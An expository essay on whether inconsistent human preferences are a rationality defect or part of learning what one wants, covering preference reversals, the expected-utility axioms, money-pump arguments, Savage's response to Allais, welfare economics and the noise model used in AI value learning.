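# Inconsistent human preferences: a defect, or a source of learning?

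## What it means for preferences to be inconsistent

A set of preferences is inconsistent when no single stable ranking of the options fits all of them. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have studied such preferences since the middle of the twentieth century, often by asking people to choose between gambles. They still disagree about whether an inconsistency is a mistake or a normal part of working out what one wants. The dispute also matters for AI, because developers train many AI systems on people's choices and ratings.

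A preference reversal occurs when someone chooses one option but puts a higher price on the other. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic devised the standard example, which uses two gambles. The safe gamble gives 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and one chance in 36 of losing $1. The long shot gives 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and 25 chances in 36 of losing $1.50. On average they pay almost the same, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people choose the safe gamble when they have to play one. But when the same people name the lowest price at which they would sell each gamble, they often put the higher price on the long shot.

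*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, by Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), reported three experiments with pairs of this kind. In the largest, 173 students chose between imaginary gambles, did about an hour of other work, and then priced each gamble on its own. Of these students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe gamble. The pair with 35 chances in 36 comes from the smallest experiment, in which 14 students played for points that converted into money, and eleven of them reversed at least once. *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, gives the dollar version of that pair. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also by Lichtenstein and Slovic, reported reversals outside the laboratory, among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

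Their explanation is that people price and choose by different methods. Prices and prizes are both sums of money, so someone pricing the long shot starts from its $16 prize and adjusts downward for the poor odds, usually by too little. Someone choosing between the gambles has no such starting point and can compare their odds and losses directly. In the remaining experiment, which used 49 pairs of gambles, the ratio of the two prizes correlated with how many people bid more for the long shot (0.55) but not with how many chose the safe gamble (−0.03).

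### The axioms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a person's comparative evaluation. Ana prefers tea to coffee if she rates tea above coffee, even if nobody offers her either. Preferences are states of mind, whereas choices are actions. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, but most economists did not go that far. Because preferences and choices differ, a person with consistent preferences can still choose inconsistently, and much of the later argument concerns this difference.

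A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options (for example, tea 2, coffee 1, water 0). For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences satisfy two consistency rules, or axioms.

- **Completeness:** of any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Ana prefers tea, prefers coffee, or does not mind which she gets.
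- **Transitivity:** whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If Ana prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she prefers tea to water.

The numbers 2, 1 and 0 show only an order. To measure how much more someone likes one thing than another, decision theorists use lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a traveller who ranks a holiday in Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam third, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok's utility is 3/4. This method works only if the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility, which is the average of its prizes' utilities, each weighted by its probability. That assumption needs a further axiom.

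- **Independence:** a preference between two gambles does not change when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. If Ana prefers tea to coffee, she also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a person's preferences over lotteries fit some expected utility function if and only if they satisfy these three axioms and a more technical one, continuity. Continuity requires that for any A, B and C ranked in that order, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

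### Ways of breaking them

The clearest case of inconsistent preferences is a cycle. Suppose a shopper is comparing three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is nicer and she finds the other balls equally attractive. She prefers box 2 to box 3 because of the green ball, and box 3 to box 1 because of the blue one. Each comparison makes sense by itself, but together they violate transitivity, and it is impossible to number the boxes so that the one she prefers in each pair has the higher number. A dealer could in principle charge her a small fee each time she traded her box for one she preferred, until she had paid to get back the box she started with. This series of trades is known as a money pump.

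Preference reversals break the rule that two equivalent ways of asking for a preference should get the same answer, which utility theorists rarely stated because it seemed too obvious. Framing effects break a related rule, that two logically equivalent descriptions of an option should get the same answer. A patient breaks this second rule by agreeing to an operation when told that 90 in 100 people survive it, but refusing the same operation when told that it kills 10 in 100.

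The French economist Maurice Allais found a subtler case in the early 1950s. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the prize depends on the gamble.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| B | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| C | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
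| D | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer B to A, and also C to D. They usually reason that B guarantees $2,400, and a slightly bigger prize is not worth the risk of ending up with nothing. With either C or D they will probably end up with nothing anyway, so they may as well go for the bigger prize.

No utility function u over the prizes allows both preferences. Preferring B to A requires

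u(2400) > 0.01·u(0) + 0.33·u(2500) + 0.66·u(2400),

and taking 0.66·u(2400) from both sides leaves

0.34·u(2400) > 0.01·u(0) + 0.33·u(2500).

Preferring C to D requires the reverse inequality, as the table shows. The pair A and B differs from the pair C and D only in the last column. Both gambles in each pair pay the same in that column, so independence requires the chooser to ignore it.

The Allais chooser can still rank all four gambles without a cycle, but no set of stable values for the prizes would produce her ranking under expected utility. The charge of inconsistency therefore depends entirely on the independence axiom, and anyone who doubts that axiom has no reason to accept the charge. The case against cyclic preferences is harder to dismiss.

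Preferences can also reverse with delay. Suppose Ben takes $500 today over $505 tomorrow, but would take $505 in 31 days over $500 in 30 days. The standard economic model assumes that people discount the future at a constant rate, multiplying a reward's value, u, by some factor d for each day of delay. If u(500) is greater than d·u(505), it stays greater when both sides are multiplied by d thirty times, so Ben's choices don't fit the model. Here too, his answers don't conflict on the day he gives them, since the four dated payments are four different options. The conflict arises a month later, if he is as impatient then as he is now and takes the $500 he had planned to pass up.

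### Four distinctions

Ben's case raises the difference between **inconsistency at one time and change over time**. The axioms constrain what a person prefers at a given moment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, conflicting preferences at two moments are not evidence of irrationality, because people change their minds, and experiments on transitivity have often failed to distinguish such changes from inconsistency. This is a problem for experimenters, who have to ask their questions one after another. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's largest experiment, an hour passed between the choices and the prices. But a change of mind seems a poor explanation of their result, since most of the students would have had to change their minds in the same direction within that hour.

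*Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation* (Ertemel, 2026) models a person who chooses first in the ordinary way and then after fuller deliberation. Each way of choosing is consistent on its own, but the two can disagree about a pair of options. When they do, the deliberate choice always favours the option that is strictly better on the dimension that deliberation emphasises. An observer who pooled the two sets of choices would see inconsistency, even though in the model the person revises their choices in a definite direction.

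**Inconsistency also differs from having no preference yet.** Many thoughtful people can't say whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty, and many philosophers deny that reason obliges them to have an answer. A preference may be missing for several reasons. A person may have a settled ranking that she has not yet worked out, several rankings may be open to her with nothing so far to decide between them, or the options may differ in ways she can never put on one scale. Only the first case gives her something to discover in the ordinary sense.

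A missing preference can easily be mistaken for an inconsistent one. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), people who collect preference data often force respondents to choose between options they cannot compare. A fully rational respondent may then pick x on one occasion and y on another, and so look error-prone. It is unclear whether the students in the gambling experiments were in this position. On a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), those who chose the safe gamble rated their preference at 3.10 on average when they went on to reverse it and at 3.06 when they did not. These ratings are evidence against indifference, but they leave open whether the preference existed before the question. Some psychologists hold that people form many preferences only when someone asks, and such a preference could feel just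 as strong.

**Random variation and systematic patterns** also need separate treatment. A tired respondent sometimes ticks the wrong box, so over many questions her answers will contradict each other even if her preferences never change. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether such slips could explain their data. They assumed that a student truly prefers the safe gamble with probability p, whether choosing or pricing, and misreports that preference at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. To fit the observed frequencies, p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270 in the three experiments, but it can never exceed 0.25. The nearest possible value, at p = 0.5, would make reversals equally common in both directions. In the largest experiment, 42.5% of the responses combined a choice of the safe gamble with a higher price for the long shot, and 3.1% went the other way. Slips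 may have contributed to the reversals, but they cannot explain all of them.

Irregular answers aren't necessarily mistakes either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) discusses annotators, the people who compare pairs of AI-written answers so that developers can train a model on their choices. An annotator who picks answer A over answer B in 75% of contexts might have a weak but real preference for A, with the variation coming from legitimate considerations that matter more in some contexts than in others. From her choices alone, it would be hard to distinguish her from someone who always prefers A but picks B by mistake a quarter of the time.

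The distinction people most often blur is between learning by the person and learning by someone who observes the person. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought reversals were valuable for what they reveal about human judgment. Psychologists benefit from that knowledge, but the students they studied might have learned nothing new about themselves.

Observers can also create the inconsistency they report. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) traces the inconsistencies an observer meets to three sources: the observer may be using the wrong model of the person, the person may misperceive the outcomes, or she may answer a question wrongly. In the paper's example of a wrong model, the person follows cumulative prospect theory, a rival to expected utility in which people distort probabilities and judge outcomes as gains or losses. An observer who fits an expected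 utility model to her answers can rule out her true preferences. The observer then needs a better model, and she has nothing to correct.

### Two views

The **defect view** holds that inconsistency in preferences is a failure of rationality or an error in carrying out one's real preferences. On this view, a person who finds an inconsistency in her preferences should remove it, and anyone trying to work out what she wants should disregard it.

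According to the **learning view**, inconsistency is part of how people discover, form and revise what they want, so removing an inconsistency too early can keep a person from finding out or deciding something.

Both views come in a descriptive form, about what people do, and a normative form, about what they ought to do. The descriptive defect view is that people have consistent latent preferences, and their choices are inconsistent because error distorts those preferences. The normative defect view is that rationality requires preferences to satisfy the axioms, which *Money-Pump Arguments* defends at book length. The descriptive learning view is that people come to know or settle what they want through conflicting preferences. The normative learning view is that a reasonable person may stay inconsistent for a time, and perhaps sometimes should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's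 *Preferences* records one motive for this normative view, the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that reasons have no preset weights and a person gives them weights in deciding. If Nozick was right, there may be no latent ranking before the decision for error to distort.

Evidence for a descriptive claim does not automatically support a normative one. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that preference reversals cast doubt on expected utility as a description of how people decide, but added that one need not call the behaviour irrational. Someone can also accept the learning view as psychology and the defect view as a norm, holding that people learn through inconsistency but that a better reasoner would not need to.

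Writers on AI safety often make a third sort of claim, as EJT pointed out in an essay on the LessWrong forum. They claim that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy an axiom, whereas the usual claim elsewhere is that rationality requires agents to satisfy it. The claim about artificial agents is a prediction, and it could be wrong even if the axiom were a good norm.

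## The case that inconsistency is a failure of rationality

The claim that preferences ought to satisfy the axioms needs a justification. Decision theorists often cite representation theorems, which link the axioms to maximising expected utility but don't show why anyone's preferences ought to satisfy them. Most of the dispute has been over whether money pumps can justify the axioms.

### What the theorems prove

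Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers lotteries with known odds, but in most decisions, such as whether to bet on a particular horse, the odds are unknown. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage extended the result to such cases. He began with acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world (Pawitan and Lee, 2021, *On rereading Savage*). A bet on a horse is an act that pays, say, $100 if the horse wins and nothing otherwise.

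Savage proposed seven axioms for preferences between acts. One requires preferences to be complete and transitive. Another requires that someone who prefers betting on horse B to betting on horse A for a $100 prize also prefers betting on B when the prize is $200. If she follows this axiom, her choice of horse shows which one she thinks is more likely to win, whatever the prize.

He then proved that a person's preferences satisfy all seven axioms if and only if one can assign probabilities to events and utilities to consequences so that she prefers one act to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Her preferences determine the probabilities uniquely, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given.

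The theorem shows that someone who obeys the axioms behaves *as if* she were maximising expected utility, even if she has never heard of utility and doesn't know her own probabilities. On this reading, the utilities and probabilities summarise her preferences, so they can't be her reason for having them. If she breaks an axiom, it follows only that no such numbers fit her preferences. Whether she has done anything wrong depends on whether she already had a reason to obey the axiom.

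Savage knew that he had no proof of such a reason. He compared his axioms to the rules of logic and wanted them mainly "to police my own decisions for consistency", but he conceded that he couldn't refute a critic who rejected the comparison. Instead, he reported his own experience, in a passage quoted in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020). When someone pointed out a cycle in his preferences, he felt uncomfortable in much the same way as when he found that his beliefs contradicted each other. *Savage revisited (with discussion)* (1986) makes a weaker claim for the theory, treating an expected utility analysis of a decision as merely an argument by analogy.

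### Pumping money

A money pump is supposed to give people a reason to obey even if they feel no such discomfort. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first example in 1955. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson opens his 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments* with a version of it.

A university offers a scholar a post as full professor at $5,000 a year, associate professor at $5,500, or assistant professor at $6,000. She prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each time the higher rank costs her only $500. But she prefers assistant to full, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank. The dean gives her the full professor's contract, then offers to swap it for the assistant professor's for $20, and she pays. For another $20 he swaps that for the associate professor's contract, and for a third $20 he gives her back the full professor's.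 She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and her preferences would lead her to make the same trades again.

The pump works only if each preference is worth more than $20 to her. She could escape by refusing to pay anything for a contract she prefers, but Gustafsson replies that if she really prefers one thing to another, she should be willing to pay some amount for it, perhaps a tiny one.

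Preference reversals allow a similar scheme. Suppose Carla would choose ticket A, a safe gamble, over ticket B, a long shot, but prices A at $3 and B at $5. A dealer sells her B for $5, swaps it for A, which she prefers, and then buys A from her for $3. She is back to having no ticket and has lost $2. This assumes that she would pay as much for a ticket as she would ask when selling it. People often ask more than they would pay, which would shrink the dealer's profit, but he still makes money as long as she would pay more than $3 for B.

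Gustafsson needs only a possible situation in which someone knowingly pays for what she could have kept for free, because he thinks whether a person is rational shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet. He doesn't claim that anyone is likely to meet such a dean or dealer, and whether real people ever lose money this way is a separate, empirical question.

He also assumes her preferences stay the same throughout. A scholar who changed her mind before each offer could pay the same $60 without having cyclic preferences at any moment, and the argument would not apply to her. This matters for the learning view, which is largely about people whose preferences are changing.

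### Seeing the trades coming

In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick pointed out that someone who knows what is coming can refuse a trade that would lead to a loss. If the scholar knows the dean's three offers in advance, she can work backwards from the last one. Once she holds the associate's contract, she will pay to get the full professorship back. Accepting the second swap would therefore leave her where she started, $60 poorer. She would rather stop with the assistant's contract, so she accepts the first swap and refuses the second. She has paid $20 for a contract she prefers to her original one, so nobody has exploited her.

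Gustafsson grants this. If the dean succeeds only because he knows more than the scholar does, her loss need not mean she is irrational. Defenders of the money-pump argument therefore need a scheme that works even on someone who knows all about it.

*Money Pump with Foresight* describes a money pump with a persistent exploiter. In Gustafsson's version of this idea, the exploiter repeats offers that the person has turned down. But the reasoning behind it makes the strong assumption that she would trust herself to choose rationally even after choosing irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this assumption by using decisions in which every recommended choice ends the dealings.

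The pump of this kind in *Money-Pump Arguments* can be retold with the dean. The scholar holds the full professor's contract. The dean tells her that for $20 he will leave her alone with it. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate's contract as a free swap. If she refuses that too, he will offer her the assistant's contract as a free swap. If she refuses all three offers, she keeps the full professorship and pays nothing. Again she works backwards:

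| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last: free swap for assistant | assistant | full | accepts |
| Middle: free swap for associate | associate | assistant, from the last offer | accepts |
| First: pay $20 to be left alone | full, less $20 | associate, from the middle offer | accepts |

So she pays $20 at the start to keep a contract that she could have kept for nothing. She pays because she foresees everything that would follow. With a longer series of offers, Gustafsson raises the payment above $1,000,000.

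A critic might say that paying was sensible because she knew she would give in later, so she had no way at the start to ensure that she kept the contract for free. Gustafsson agrees that paying was sensible given her preferences. He criticises the preferences themselves, because the cycle stops her from relying on herself to refuse. This is a good reply, and it shows that foresight fails as a general defence of cycles.

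The philosopher Isaac Levi concluded in *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books* (2002) that arguments about offers spread over time fail to prove their claims. Rabinowicz reports in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books* that Levi thought an argument from exploitation is valid only if all the offers come at once. Levy (2014) argues in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic* that the usual objections can be rebuilt even against a version in which the dean's offers are simultaneous.

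Rabinowicz takes a middle position, arguing that all these schemes work only on someone who decides offer by offer. If the scholar could make one binding decision about all the offers together, she would see the loss and reject the package. So the arguments show at most that anyone who wants to be able to decide piecemeal had better have consistent preferences. That is still a serious consideration, because deciding everything together is demanding and people often can't control what they will do later. But it only makes consistency useful in practice, which is less than the defect view claims. Rabinowicz does think transitivity has a strong claim to be a rule of rationality, though not because of money pumps.

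### Sticking to a plan

The scholar might also decide at the outset to refuse all three offers, and then stick to that decision. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. If she can do it, she keeps her contract and her money without having to change her cyclic preferences.

Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how she might manage it and rejects them all as defences of cyclic preferences. On one account, she refuses the last offer even though she would then rather have the assistant's contract. He thinks it irrational to choose against a preference that already takes into account everything she cares about. On another, adopting the plan changes her preferences, so that she now likes the full professorship best. She then escapes the dean because her preferences are no longer cyclic, which supports the view that cyclic preferences are a defect.

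On a third account, she cares about keeping to her plans. She prefers the assistant's contract to the full professorship, but she would rather have the full professorship and have kept to her plan than have the assistant's contract and have abandoned the plan. Gustafsson replies that having made a plan is no reason to follow it when the reasons for making it no longer apply. Caring about avoiding a money pump at that point would be like caring about a sunk cost.

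Gustafsson's reply to resolute choice is weaker than his reply about foresight. It relies on a principle he calls decision-tree separability, which holds that what it is rational to do now depends only on what can still happen. Defenders of resolute choice reject that principle. They can say that people who keep to their plans do better by their own standards than people who reconsider at every step, and that this is reason enough to keep to a plan. Gustafsson answers that the benefit existed when the person made the plan and is gone by the time she would rather abandon it. But this will not persuade someone who thinks rationality applies to whole plans rather than to single moments.

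The arguments for the other axioms face further difficulties, though the one for independence is fairly strong. Someone who makes the Allais choices prefers gamble C from the earlier table, which pays $2,500 on tickets 2–34 and otherwise nothing, to D, which pays $2,400 on tickets 1–34. Suppose she holds C, and a dealer asks for $1 to make no further offers. If she refuses and the draw is in 1–34, he will offer her a sure $2,400 in place of her gamble before she learns the exact number. She values certainty, so she would probably accept. Refusing to pay therefore amounts to holding D, so she pays $1 for a gamble she could have kept for free.

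The argument from exploitation is weaker for completeness. Suppose Dan can't rank an apple against an orange, and still couldn't if the apple were slightly bruised. He may swap his apple for an orange, then the orange for a bruised apple, and end up with something plainly worse than he had. But nothing forces him to make the second swap, and if he keeps the orange, the dealer has gained nothing in particular. Gustafsson admits that such schemes are implausible as ways of exploiting people. To show that Dan is irrational, Gustafsson needs extra premises, including the claim that a series of choices can't be irrational unless one of the choices in it is.

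### Savage changes his mind

In May 1952 Savage presented his axioms at a symposium in Paris. During a lunch break Allais asked him to make two hypothetical choices between gambles. Savage's answers broke one of his own axioms, the one that plays the part of independence in his system. He later set the gambles out as a lottery with a hundred tickets:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
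|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Allais had given Savage only the prizes and their probabilities, and in that form Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. The table showed him that if the draw is in 12–100, it makes no difference which gamble of the pair he holds. If it is in 1–11, both pairs offer the same choice between a sure $500,000 and a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000. He found that he preferred the sure $500,000, so he kept his preference for Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He wrote that "I have corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his first answer.

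He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56. A radio would bring the price to $2,228.41, and the difference seems trifling. Then the man asks himself whether he would spend $93.85 on a radio if he already owned the car, and realises that he wouldn't.

This makes Savage the defect view's own example of self-revision. He took an inconsistency as a sign that something had gone wrong, thought again, and ended up with preferences that he endorsed. (Whether other people do the same when they see their Allais choices laid out is a question for experiments.)

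The philosopher John Broome has argued that believing in a rule of rationality doesn't by itself give a person a way to reason into obeying it. Dietrich and colleagues show that Savage didn't try to reason this way. He reasoned about the gambles themselves, without arguing that his axiom required him to prefer Gamble 3. He would rather have Gamble 3 if one of tickets 1–11 was drawn, and he didn't mind which gamble he had if any other ticket was drawn, so he preferred Gamble 3 overall. The crucial step was to consult his taste on a question he hadn't previously asked himself. Nor did he use an argument to remove his old preference. Savage wrote that when he contemplated a cycle of preferences, he would find that at least one of them was "not a preference at all, at any rate not any more".

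The axiom also didn't determine which preference he should change. He could have kept Gamble 4 and switched from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, which Pawitan and Lee argue would have fitted his system better. If Gamble 3 had no prize on ticket 1, Gamble 4 would be clearly superior, since it pays five times as much on the same ten tickets. Putting $500,000 back on one ticket in a hundred is a small change, and another of Savage's axioms implies that a small enough change doesn't reverse a preference, so Gamble 4 should still be preferred. The same steps favour Gamble 2 over Gamble 1. The obstacle is aversion to risk, which none of the axioms requires.

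Their argument isn't strict, because the axiom guarantees only that *some* change is small enough, not that a change of one ticket in a hundred is. But they are right that Savage needed more than consistency to reach his answer. Under the axioms he had to give up one of his preferences, and he relied on his own taste to choose which.

### Which differences count

Another way to deal with an inconsistency is to deny that it exists. In an example of Broome's, a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. His preferences seem to form a cycle, but he explains that staying at home would be cowardly if he could go mountaineering, but not if he could visit Rome. So "staying at home" covers two different outcomes, and once he separates them the cycle disappears.

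Anyone with cyclic preferences can defend them by redescribing the options. If Eve prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to cake, and cake to an apple, she can insist that an apple instead of a banana is a different outcome from an apple instead of cake. Broome argued that if people may divide up outcomes however they like, they can redescribe any cycle out of existence, and transitivity then rules nothing out. The axioms therefore need a limit on which differences between outcomes count.

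Gustafsson counts two outcomes as different only if a rational person may prefer one to the other. The man can rationally care about being a coward, but not about the bare fact that the alternative was Rome rather than the mountains. So if he would still choose mountaineering over staying at home when staying at home wasn't cowardly, his preferences are cyclic again.

Some limit of this kind seems unavoidable, but it changes what the defect view claims. Many decision theorists liked the axioms because they seemed to leave people free to want anything, as long as their wants fitted together. With such a limit, someone has to judge which wants are reasonable before anyone can tell whether they fit. Gustafsson acknowledges that his approach is no longer purely formal. Whether the Allais choices violate independence depends on this judgement. If a rational person may treat winning nothing after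 turning down a certain $2,400 as worse than simply winning nothing, because of the regret, then the two zeros on ticket 1 are different outcomes and the choices needn't violate independence.

The economist Amartya Sen reached a related conclusion in the early 1990s by looking at choices. A guest who sees one apple left in the fruit bowl politely takes nothing, but if there are two, he takes one. His apparent preference between an apple and nothing reverses when a second apple is added, which breaks a standard rule of consistent choice. Yet his behaviour is reasonable, because he wants an apple but doesn't want to take the last one.

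In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. She learns something about her host from the extra option. Sen argued that choices are not statements and can't contradict each other by themselves. An observer needs to know what the person is trying to do before calling her choices inconsistent.

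Sen's argument weakens any charge of irrationality that rests on choices alone, but it doesn't excuse every inconsistency. The guest has a coherent ranking once his manners are included in it. But the scholar with the three contracts has said she wants rank and pay, and neither aim explains why she should spend $60 to end up where she began.

### Grace's question

Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, has asked whether even this should bother the scholar. To an onlooker with consistent preferences, the scholar has thrown away $60. But according to her own preferences, she has bought three improvements, each worth more to her than the $20 it cost. Why should she treat the loss as a reason to change her preferences about contracts, rather than treat those preferences as a reason not to mind the loss?

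Grace thinks the problem is more serious, because an inconsistency can spread. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. She will swap $2 for an apple and the apple for $1, losing a dollar, or make the swaps in reverse and gain one, and she won't mind either. Chains of swaps extend this to anything else she values in dollars or apples, until almost everything is worth the same to her as everything else. She can then judge that it would be better to become more coherent, and also that it would be better to become less coherent.

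Gustafsson would answer that losing money is irrational only for someone who prefers more money to less, as the scholar does. If she compares the full professorship with the same job and $60 less, she wants the $60, and that preference is her own, not an onlooker's. But her preferences about the contracts are also her own, and they lead step by step to the opposite conclusion. Giving priority to the direct comparison assumes part of what Grace is asking about.

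A more modest answer is that most people's inconsistencies involve only a few of their preferences. The scholar's wish for more money fits with nearly everything else she wants, while she could drop one of her three preferences about contracts and hardly notice. She therefore has a reason to become more coherent, provided that the rest of her preferences are reasonably consistent. This argument doesn't apply to an agent whose preferences conflict everywhere.

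Grace notes that slightly incoherent people don't seem to regard everything as equally good, and she has the impression that they become more coherent over time. She wants to know what makes them more coherent, and whether it would have the same effect on an alien AI mind. If the cause is the kind of discomfort that Savage described, it would not affect a mind that didn't feel it.

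## Inconsistency as error to be filtered out, in welfare economics and in AI value learning

Policymakers and AI developers often have to act on what other people want, even when those people's choices conflict. In welfare economics and in value learning, where an AI system infers what people want, the usual method is to assume that each person has consistent underlying preferences and that errors distort their choices. Economists look for the distorted choices and set them aside, while AI developers mostly assume that the errors are random and will average out.

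### Setting choices aside

Suppose a cafeteria's customers mostly take fruit when the fruit is at eye level, and cake when the cake is. Economists traditionally judged how well off people were by what they chose, but these customers' choices don't show which food makes them better off. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argued that since a cafeteria manager has to put the food somewhere, she may as well put it where customers will choose better by their own standards. This assumes that customers have such standards. The usual explanation for their inconsistency is that a customer has a stable preference, perhaps for staying healthy, but inattention or weak self-control can keep her from acting on it.

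In the 2000s the economists B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a general procedure for such cases. The analyst starts with all of a person's choices and removes those she made when something impaired her understanding. The remaining choices form her welfare-relevant domain, and only these count as evidence of what is good for her. For example, if she took the cake because a label misstated its sugar content, the analyst would ignore that choice.

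The hard part is deciding which choices to remove. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, compared three methods in experiments with more than 4,000 people. They call a choice improvable if a planner would have chosen differently, given the same information, full knowledge of the person's objectives and a perfect ability to optimise. This definition assumes that the person has objectives.

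In the main experiment, 999 people chose between options such as $23 for certain and an 80% chance of $30. Other tasks cut both probabilities to a fifth, giving a 20% chance of $23 or a 16% chance of $30. Independence requires the same preference in both tasks, because the second pair is the first pair mixed with an 80% chance of nothing. But people took the safer option about 15 percentage points less often in the second kind of task. This common ratio effect is closely related to the Allais choices.

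The leading method is to check whether people understood the task. Participants filled in a table of the odds and prizes before choosing, and they got 11% of the tables wrong. The effect was larger when the table was right (15 points) than when it was wrong (8 points), so misunderstanding doesn't explain it.

Some economists treat low confidence in a choice as a sign of error. By that standard, people made a mistake when they did *not* show the effect.

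A third method is to look for the same pattern in a task where it has to be a mistake. Participants made choices that involved no risk, such as between $23 and 0.8 × $30, and showed a similar pattern. That would make the effect an error, but the pattern was much weaker among participants who had understood that these tasks carried no risk.

Whether a given choice stayed in the welfare-relevant domain could therefore depend on the method. When the researchers asked people why they lacked confidence, many doubted that the gamble would pay off, while others were nearly indifferent or saw no clear answer to which option was better. An analyst who discards these choices as errors may be discarding cases in which the person had not yet decided what she wanted.

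Bernheim and colleagues accept that evidence can't show a person's objectives to be wrong. If someone knows everything about the effects of sugary drinks and still thinks the pleasure is worth it, no further fact can show that she is wrong. This is a sensible limit on paternalism, but it means the analyst takes her objectives as given and never asks how she formed them or whether she is still forming them.

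### Whether reasoning could produce consistent preferences

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected in 2016 that behavioural economists assume an "inner rational agent" and never give it a psychology. When a person's choices vary with the context, economists often attribute this to reasoning error, which implies that correct reasoning would have led her to consistent preferences. But they don't describe that reasoning. If a customer has no preference between fruit and cake until she sees the counter, it may not be irrational for her to let the display decide. (Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman have made a broader attack on paternalism from a similar starting point.)

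One way to answer the objection is to describe the reasoning. In *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019) worked out what reasoning can achieve if it works as Broome describes. On his account, reasoning is a conscious process in which a person's existing attitudes lead her to form a new one. For example, someone who intends to swim and believes that swimming requires undressing forms an intention to undress. Reasoning of this kind can add attitudes, but it can't remove them or start from the absence of one.

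The results depend on what a rule of rationality demands.

| What the rule demands | Example | Can reasoning achieve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with certain attitudes must also have another | Transitivity | Yes |
| Nobody may have certain attitudes together | No cycles | No |
| Everyone must have at least one of several attitudes | Completeness | Only at the risk of creating contradictions |

The scholar with the three contracts shows how reasoning can make preferences transitive without removing a cycle. She prefers full professor to associate and associate to assistant, so she can reason to a new preference for full over assistant. But she still has her old preference for assistant over full. If she keeps reasoning this way, she will end up preferring every post to every other. Her preferences will then be transitive but more contradictory than when she began.

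Completeness raises a different difficulty. Suppose a customer can't rank fruit against cake. She could adopt a rule of always preferring fruit, but the rule would be arbitrary. If she already preferred cake to nuts and nuts to fruit, the rule would also create a cycle. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that some choices that vary with context may be evidence of incomplete preferences rather than mistakes.

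The negative results follow almost directly from Broome's premise that reasoning can't remove an attitude. Formal theories of belief revision do allow removal, and anyone who accepts that kind of reasoning can avoid the problem. The paper also describes how reasoning might help indirectly. A new preference might displace an old one, or the old one might fade once the reasons for it are gone. Savage reported something similar when he found that one of his conflicting preferences was no longer a preference at all.

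But a preference's fading doesn't show that it was the mistaken one. I think the result challenges people who rely on latent preferences more than it refutes the idea that such preferences exist. They need to explain what reasoning leads from inconsistent preferences to consistent ones, and why it leads to one consistent ranking instead of another.

### The noise model

Developers of value learning seldom look for individual errors. They make an assumption about how often errors happen. In the noise model, a person has a fixed utility function and departs from it at random, less often when more is at stake. The probability that she chooses option i is

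P(i) = e^(β·u(i)) / Σ e^(β·u(j)),

where u(i) is the option's utility and the sum runs over all the options she has. The number β measures how reliably she follows her utilities. If β is 0 she chooses completely at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option.

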